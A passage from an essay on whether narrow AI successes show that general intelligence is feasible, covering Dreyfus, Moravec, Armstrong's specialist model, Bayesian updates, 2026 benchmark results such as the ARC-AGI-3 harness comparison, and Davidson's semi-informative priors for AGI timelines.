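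*A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) generalizes Dreyfus's objection. He credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy" for the mistake of treating limited early success as a sound basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared early claims about AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

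The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is mostly fair, but height alone doesn't show whether something is a first step. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, but it was a step towards the moon because engineers could build bigger ones. The monkey can't go beyond the top of the tree. To judge whether a success in AI is a first step, we need to ask what else its method can do. Deep Blue looks more like the monkey. AlphaZero is harder to place because its method did extend to other problems, and nobody could tell from the games alone where it would stop.

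Mitchell goes further than Dreyfus and calls it a fallacy to think that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She observes that many systems learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answers on a test without the skill the test is named after. When machines outscored hired workers on one reading-comprehension data set, news reports announced that computers were better than people at reading.

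*If Anyone Builds It* offers a possible reply with its view that generality comes in degrees. This is compatible with Mitchell's view if we separate skill from breadth. Doubling Deep Blue's speed would have made it better at chess without bringing it any closer to playing checkers, so Mitchell is right that a stronger narrow system needn't be more general. But a method that learns three games is broader than one that plays a single game. There may be a continuum of breadth, even if people would disagree about how to measure it, and some of the successes were advances in breadth.

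Both sides sometimes read too much into missed deadlines, which are evidence that forecasters misjudged the timing but only weak evidence that the task can't be done. Mitchell opens her paper with companies and commentators who promised self-driving cars by 2020. None of those promises came true, but by 2026 Narayanan could write that such cars were on the road and already much safer than human drivers. Simon's prediction that a computer would win at chess came true thirty years late.

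### Moravec's paradox

Chess appealed partly because people find it hard. The assumption was that if a machine could do something only clever people do well, the easy things would follow. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

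Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, and they work so well that we don't notice how hard their tasks are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it only seems intrinsically hard because we haven't mastered it yet. If so, a win at chess removes one of the easier obstacles, and the harder problem of matching a lizard's perception and movement remains.

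Narayanan replies that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it may come from the choice of examples, since the tasks people discuss are the ones where humans and machines differ. Thousands of tasks, such as measuring how bright a picture is, are easy for both, but nobody writes papers about them. Many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly don't work on them.

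A hypothetical example illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, each easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, with 100 in each of the four combinations. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are then uncorrelated. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only ten from each of the other two groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.8.

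Narayanan also offers computer vision as a counterexample to Moravec's paradox. People used to cite it as one of the hard problems that the paradox explained, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but suitable chips were not yet available. Narayanan adds that reasoning turned out to be easy only in closed domains such as chess, where all the rules are specified.

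This weakens Moravec's paradox as a way to predict what machines will do next, but it doesn't justify the inference from chess. Inferring "machines will soon do what people find easy" from "machines can do what people find hard" assumes that difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for machines. Moravec thought the relation was inverse, and Narayanan doubts that there is a simple one. On either view, a machine's victory over a grandmaster doesn't show that machines will soon be able to fold laundry.

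### Armstrong's case for lowering the prior

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that anyone who had estimated the feasibility of general intelligence in 1956 should have lowered that estimate in light of the narrow successes. AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence from the start, but had made great progress on narrow tasks and very little on general ones. Programs mastered chess without understanding it, won *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and drove cars while being able to do little else.

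Armstrong used "feasibility" to mean more than how hard such a system would be to build. He mainly questioned the assumption that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to reach a goal in a particular field. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible, and he saw ways round his own doubts, since engineers might connect specialised systems or build one that is good at writing specialised programs. But he noted that people and computers already have trouble working together, and thought that very different machine intelligences might too.

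The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that if specialists were better, evolution should already have filled every ecological and economic niche with species of specialised intelligence. Instead, one species learned to do hundreds or thousands of jobs, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced a specialist in any of them.

Armstrong wasn't sure that evolution was a good comparison. He answered that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that people score poorly on abstract measures such as the one behind AIXI. He accepted that humans have been very successful, but took this to show that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", especially when each generation builds on the last. It wouldn't follow that more general intelligence brings much more success. According to another comment in the exchange, returns to intelligence don't seem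 to diminish much between ordinary people and von Neumann, so it would be surprising if they started to diminish just above him.

Wei Dai's point seems strong for new kinds of work. Chemical engineering, for example, is too recent for evolution to have produced a specialist in it, but a general learner could take it up within a few generations. The point is weaker for a single fixed task that a company can work on for decades, such as chess.

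Armstrong then added a model to show how specialists could still do better. In the model, a mind has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three scores, so a mind with almost none of one ability is weak, as Wei Dai's comment seemed to require. Armstrong compared the following three minds, which are assumed to take the same effort to build.

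| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. Joining two specialists may not help either. In Armstrong's example, combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone. If both had kept their strengths, the combined mind would have been (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

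This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two minds are equally hard to build, though the balanced one has 30 points in total and the lopsided one has 110. If every point were equally hard to add, a builder who could manage 110 would do far better to spread them evenly, for a power of about 49,000. Armstrong suggests that some points might be harder to add than others because high social ability could be fairly easy to build but specialised, so that improving the same mind's spatial ability would upset a delicate balance. That's possible, and he claims no more. The model shows that Wei Dai's argument isn't conclusive, and it leads Armstrong to suggest that the most effective AI might combine a bare minimum of general ability with an overwhelming advantage in one area.

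One commenter suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one for acquiring skills, which would produce a specialised module for each field. Three years later AlphaZero did roughly this for board games. The result partly supports both Armstrong, because each player it produced was a specialist, and Wei Dai, because one general method produced them all.

### The inference in numbers

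Bayes' rule shows when a success should raise or lower the probability of a claim. Suppose the claim that general methods are the easiest route to expert performance has a prior probability of 50 per cent. If we learn only that a machine has beaten the chess champion, and this was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the probability stays at 50 per cent. To change it, we would need to know what method the machine used.

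Suppose that a win by a special-purpose program is 20 per cent likely if $H$ is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false. After such a win,

$$P(H\mid\text{special-purpose win})=\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.2.$$

With the odds reversed, a win by a general system raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. Applied one after another to three of the successes above, the rule gives:

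| Success | Winning method | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chips and scoring rules for chess | 20% |
| Watson, 2011 | A system built for a quiz | 6% |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | One learning method for three games | 20% |

On these assumptions, Armstrong was right in 2014 to say that the prior should have fallen, and it should have recovered a little by 2017. The percentages and labels are only illustrative. AlphaGo would have been hard to classify in 2016, because it had learned from human games of Go and nobody had yet shown that its method could learn chess. Someone who thinks that three board games show only narrow generality might count AlphaZero as only twice as likely under $H$, which would make the final figure 11 per cent.

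A low figure for $H$ wouldn't rule out AGI, because people could still cover the human range with many specialised systems. Language models, which came to dominate the field after 2020, are another test of $H$, and most of the evidence from them was still to come.

The 20 per cent is also open to question. Suppose that a general system would cost 1,000 units to develop and could then do any task, while each specialist costs 10. The general system is cheaper for anyone who wants more than 100 tasks done, but IBM wanted a machine for only one, chess. A company with one task in mind will usually build a specialist, even if general methods are cheaper for a long list of tasks. If $H$ is a claim about long lists of tasks, a special-purpose win might be 60 per cent likely when $H$ is true and 80 per cent likely when it is false, so one such win lowers the probability of $H$ only from 50 to 43 per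 cent. A general win would then be 40 per cent likely when $H$ is true and 20 per cent likely when it is false, and would raise the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. With these figures, Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero together move $H$ from 50 to 53 per cent.

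## How broad and how uneven current systems are

Language models are the next test of whether general methods are the easiest route to expert performance. AlphaZero's method learned three games, but it had to train a separate player for each. By late 2026 one model could work in fields that have little in common. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a single model, which the company offers under two names with different safeguards, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which the model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than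 1,000 subagents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. These are a company's claims about its own product, but even if only half were true, the model would work in more fields than any program from the chess era did.

Such models make the usual definition of a narrow system ambiguous, because a model trained for one task can turn out to do many. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker called GPT-3 awesome at its "designed-in goal of extrapolating text". GPT-3 was as narrow as Deep Blue if we judge it by that goal, since it was trained to predict the next piece of text. But its uses were broad, because people can set out many mental tasks as text to continue. So we have to judge narrowness by what a system can do, whatever its makers trained it on. Fable 5.2 clearly isn't narrow by that standard, though it could still fall well short of competence across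 the human range if it fails at enough of the things people do.

### An uneven profile

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. It also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI says the model has reached the ceiling of both tests. But it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times.

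OpenAI has also published success rates for the agents its own researchers use. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for four kinds of work.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Astra) | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (Astra) | 97.6% |
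| Monitoring the training of models (OpenAI's agents) | 79% |
| Answering technical questions (OpenAI's agents) | 72% |
| AutomationBench (Astra) | 41.4% |
| Building environments to train and test models (OpenAI's agents) | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models (OpenAI's agents) | 25% |

We can't read this table as a ranking of abilities, because the makers of each test decide how hard it is. To judge how uneven the profile is, we have to compare the model with people on each task. By that comparison, it is very uneven. Most mathematicians would fail FrontierMath Tier 4, while writing code to serve models is ordinary work for many engineers.

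METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap when it updated its best-known measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

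Newsroom America gives a likely reason for this unevenness. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Chess and Go had the same advantage. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because it may take months to find out whether it was good. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because code for serving models had the lowest rate of all, even though engineers can test whether such code runs and how fast.

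Uneven systems can still be very valuable. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's members or 30 per cent of its computing power. The median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices. But the staff credited people with most of the key ideas in Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and most still thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to try.

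### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon had been doubling about every four months. Someone who relies on the work might prefer the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is much shorter.

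OpenAI's figures show how far apart the two can be. Between March and the autumn, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose that the probability of success $p$ falls with the length of the task $L$ along a standard curve,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log_2\frac{h_{50}}{L},$$

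where $h_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $b$ is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, two success rates are enough to find both unknowns.

| | March | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness $b$ | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough fit, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold, nearly as fast as METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew. The second result is shaky because it depends on extending the curve to tasks less than a tenth as long as the ones OpenAI reported on. But it is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from METR's chart. He thinks tests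 favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out most of the messiness of real work.

Unevenness alone could produce this pattern. If agents always succeeded at half of the kinds of work they get and always failed at the other half, their success rate would be 50 per cent at every task length and wouldn't reach 80 even on the shortest tasks. Making them better at long tasks wouldn't help, because the failures come from the kind of work. OpenAI adds that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

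A model's score also depends on how the test counts partial success. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and a model has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It scores 95 per cent on average if the test gives partial credit, but it meets all 20 requirements only 36 per cent of the time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes tests of both kinds. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero on its main measure for a material factual error such as an invented citation.

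A third test uses questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average score on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5 and about 91 per cent. It would be 62.5 per cent if the model were always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case a user could learn which to trust it with. If every question were equally hard, the average would be about 91 per cent, because $0.91^5$ is about 0.625, and the user would have to check every answer because any of them might be wrong.

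### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. Its makers define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so they score a model partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

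The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, keeps its memory and gives it any tools. Before each move, a model like Astra writes out private reasoning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra came out, the company explains what the official harness did with this material:

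- It discarded the private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.

The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from the Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it, which is how OpenAI trains and sells its models. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort.

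| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the last row. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

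The model also matters, so TNW's headline goes too far. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 per cent to 38.3, still far below Astra's. A good enough harness may make up even that difference. The Strands Agents team, which makes a harness, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16. If that is right, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate strong models from weaker ones with good software around them.

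Whether to use 62.7 or 99.9 depends on the purpose of the score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players had no scratch pad but did keep their memory between moves. With the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

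Astra's score of 62.7 per cent may not be below human level. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily get full marks. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from different games.

A test of generality is supposed to measure what a system can do with something new, and here a change in record-keeping moved the result by 37 points. Some of that effect is unavoidable, since a person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that people can't learn games. But the score measures a model and its harness together, so a specification for AGI would have to state the harness, just as the Army stated the load and the fuel. The specification would also need to cover more than games.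 ARC Prize describes its environments as deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly bounded format, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Whether specialists still win

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists, drawing on biology and markets as well as the no-free-lunch theorem. They write that a generalist organism carries traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them, and that firms that fall below the market's standard disappear. They expect the same of AI, where a system that concentrates on one task should usually gain more than one that also devotes capacity to unrelated tasks.

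A general model did surprisingly well in robotics, the most direct test in the recent results. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the model also beat "most AI systems built specifically to control robots", and that its skills extend to tasks nobody had explicitly trained it to do. An Anthropic employee commented that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", a reference to the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge of a field.

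The general system beat "most" of the specialists, so at least one specialist may have done better, and the figures are Anthropic's own. But the specialists had every advantage that Goldfeder and colleagues describe. If we count this as a win for a general system and apply the odds used for Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero, the probability that general methods are the easiest route rises from 20 to 50 per cent on the harsher figures, and from 53 to 69 per cent on the gentler ones. If only first place counts, the probability should fall instead.

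The result was the opposite in law, where a specialised model did best. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra passed the Harvey test more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 and cost about a sixth as much to run. Astra for Law, OpenAI's version for lawyers, did better still. OpenAI made that specialist by adjusting its general model, whereas Armstrong had compared general and specialised minds as though builders had to choose between them.

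General models can also write specialised programs for their own use. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, the model began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted how patrols would move. Armstrong had suggested in 2014 that a system good at writing specialised programs might be a way round his doubts. The same approach should work for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, so a user dealing only with a general model that programs well could get superhuman chess, even if the model isn't good at chess itself.

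Performance in biology is harder to score. Hindustan Times reports that Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's model with fewer restrictions, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can deliver gene therapies, and modelled 28 of 34 (82 per cent) accurately. The newspaper doesn't report how specialised programs did on the same 34, so we can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 did better.

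Cost favours specialising models by task difficulty more than by subject. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most tasks, and an even smaller one for simple bulk work such as sorting and extracting text. OpenAI says its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost per task. As Goldfeder and colleagues predict, limited resources push companies away from using one system for everything, but each of these models still covers many subjects.

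### Pinker's remarks of 2022

In 2022 Pinker made several remarks about the state of AI that we can now check. In June he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show off how well it could fake one. His reason was that human language exists to express and perceive intentions, and GPT-3 had no way to do either.

Pinker's remark was about GPT-3, and he didn't say that no later model would do such work, but it has aged badly. OpenAI now sells a model configured for lawyers, and independent firms compete to measure how well models draft legal documents. Zvi assumes that AI wrote the customer testimonials in Anthropic's announcement. People use models for writing even if the models lack intentions. Pinker's suspicion of fluent imitation was sounder, since an invented citation can look exactly like a real one. The Harvey test has a special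 penalty for invented citations.

Pinker also doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders that his colleagues Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found, partly because these systems had no internal model of the world. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", with its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans. This is good evidence that some systems can now build such models, at least of small worlds with fixed rules. It doesn't refute Pinker's doubt about scaling, because developers have done much more since 2022 than make GPT-3 bigger.

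Pinker wrote in July 2022 that AI appeared to be "years if not decades away" from surpassing people at driving. Aaronson replied that the best self-driving prototypes already seemed close to human safety, especially as taxis in a single well-mapped city, and that regulation and public fear would be the bigger obstacles. Narayanan judged in 2026 that self-driving cars were on the road and much safer than human drivers. That makes Aaronson the better forecaster, although Pinker was right that it would take years and too pessimistic only in suggesting decades.

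He argued more broadly that progress on driving came from engineering aimed at that one problem, with no help from "an AI with a high IQ". This still looks mostly right for driving, since companies spent many years and a lot of money on it. He then multiplied the difficulty by all the tasks included in "everything", as though each would need a similar effort. Fable 5.2's results with robots are evidence against that step, because nobody had to start a separate project for each task.

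In the June exchange, Aaronson predicted that by the end of the decade we would know whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in the mathematics of networks. If the proof stands, we got the answer for mathematics about four years before his deadline.

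### Claims that AGI has arrived

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI already existed. In an account for the university, Johnson sets out their reasoning:

1. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
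2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability. No individual person has all of these, and we still call people intelligent.
3. We should judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence. The first tier is basic literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve.
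4. The best language models have reached the first two tiers.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

For the first tier, Johnson cites a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They respond to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence was not in doubt. They say that demands for perfect reliability or instant learning reflect what companies need to make money.

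The second step seems right and removes many poor objections, but the third is the weak point. When a person wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that they will remember tomorrow what they learned today, because nearly everyone does. The medal is evidence of general intelligence only under that assumption. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so the assumption fails for at least some machines. Hawking's case doesn't help, because he could still learn after he lost the use of his muscles.

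Goldfeder and colleagues reply with Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. They take it to show that intelligence takes more than language, and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places. Hawking couldn't have passed the test unaided either, though he could have told a helper what to do. Machines are getting closer to passing it. Anthropic's video shows robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, though these tasks are still some way short of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

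Chen and colleagues' conclusion is also weaker than that of the machine analogy. A machine could match one person's breadth and depth, with different gaps, and still be unable to do much of what people as a whole can do.

The dispute intensified when Astra launched. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, posted that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disagreed.

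Others have tried to be more exact. The management professor Ethan Mollick uses "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, and has applied the term to Fable 5.2. Manolo Remiddi, a commentator quoted in Entrepreneur, says AI becomes AGI when you can trust its output without checking it. Most people wouldn't meet that standard, since employers, editors and accountants routinely check human work.

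A better test, from OpenAI's charter, is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests such work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a 6.2-point gain over Astra on an internal successor to GDPval, but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

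The closest thing to an independent check comes from an employer, Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. One small research organisation doesn't represent the whole economy, and its standard is presumably higher than the average workplace's. But desk research with text, data and code ought to be the kind of work that suits these models best.

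## Priors and forecasts, and how they depend on the definition

Epoch AI's trial of six models covered only one month's systems, whereas the machine analogy is a claim about the future. A forecaster can estimate the probability of that claim by ignoring what current systems do and asking how often people reach goals of this kind. Davidson does this in detail in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in March 2021 by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he worked.

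He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at the Dartmouth conference. Since then, this person has heard only how much work and computing power the field was using, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, where AGI means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

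### One trial a year since 1956

The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. By Laplace's rule, if every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start, the next trial after $n$ failures has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 per cent for the next 16 years.

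Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule gives an implausibly high chance of AGI, at 50 per cent in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. If we count months as trials instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent.

Davidson keeps the yearly trials but makes the starting point adjustable. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first year of serious effort would have succeeded. The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that figure as failures come in. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, it's as if the forecaster had already seen one success and $N-1$ failures. After $n$ real failures, the chance of success in the next year is one in all the trials so far, real and imaginary:

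$$\frac{1}{N+n}.$$

To find the chance of failing in every one of the next $m$ years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure. Each denominator cancels the next numerator:

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}.$$

The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, or

$$\frac{m}{N-1+n+m}.$$

The last column of the table uses the formula with $n=64$, the number of failed years by 2020, and $m=16$, the number of years from 2020 to 2036. The middle column uses $n=0$ and $m=100$.

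| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12.4% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |

Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He points out that decades of failure aren't a good reason for a very low forecast. Starting from 1/1,000, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/1,064, so the forecast is low because the initial probability was low.

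His published estimate is higher, at about 8 per cent, because he also counts trials by effort. In one version, each 1 per cent increase in the total work ever done on AI is a trial. He bases each trial's chance of success on a typical field, whose workforce grows by 4.3 per cent a year. He puts the figure for AI at 11 per cent, so AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year. Replacing 64 and 16 in the formula with 160 and 40 gives 40/499, also about 8 per cent. A version based on the computing power behind the largest AI systems gives about 15 per cent, because computing power was growing even faster.

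He considers estimates from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. At the low end, the first-trial probability is 1/1,000 and computing power gets no weight. At the high end, it is 1/100, and most of the weight is on a start in 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computation as a brain is thought to use, which excludes most of the failed trials. He notes that someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 should cut the central estimate to 4.6 per cent.

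### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability is the most important input and the hardest to estimate. Davidson draws on four reference classes and calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is explicitly trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
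| Technological developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The two middle classes set upper limits on the probability of AGI. Transformative developments are rare (he assumes two in all of history), and AGI can't be more likely than all such developments together. Researchers were also trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and if each had a high chance of success, we should expect an implausible number of transformations in the next decade. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI.

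Most of the positive case therefore rests on the first class. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, supports it with a list of successes. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to a finished theory of particles by 1970. Nobody knew of the strong nuclear force in 1930, but there was an atomic bomb by 1945. The list also includes the periodic table, DNA, antibiotics, aircraft, computers, solar panels, electrification and steam engines. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

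These are all successes. The supplement acknowledges this selection bias and divides the conservative estimate by three to allow for it. It gives two reasons why the bias may not be worse: a serious field wouldn't keep up its effort for decades if the goal were hopeless, and most experts think AGI is feasible. Both reasons are fair, but without a count of comparable efforts that failed, the factor of three is a guess.

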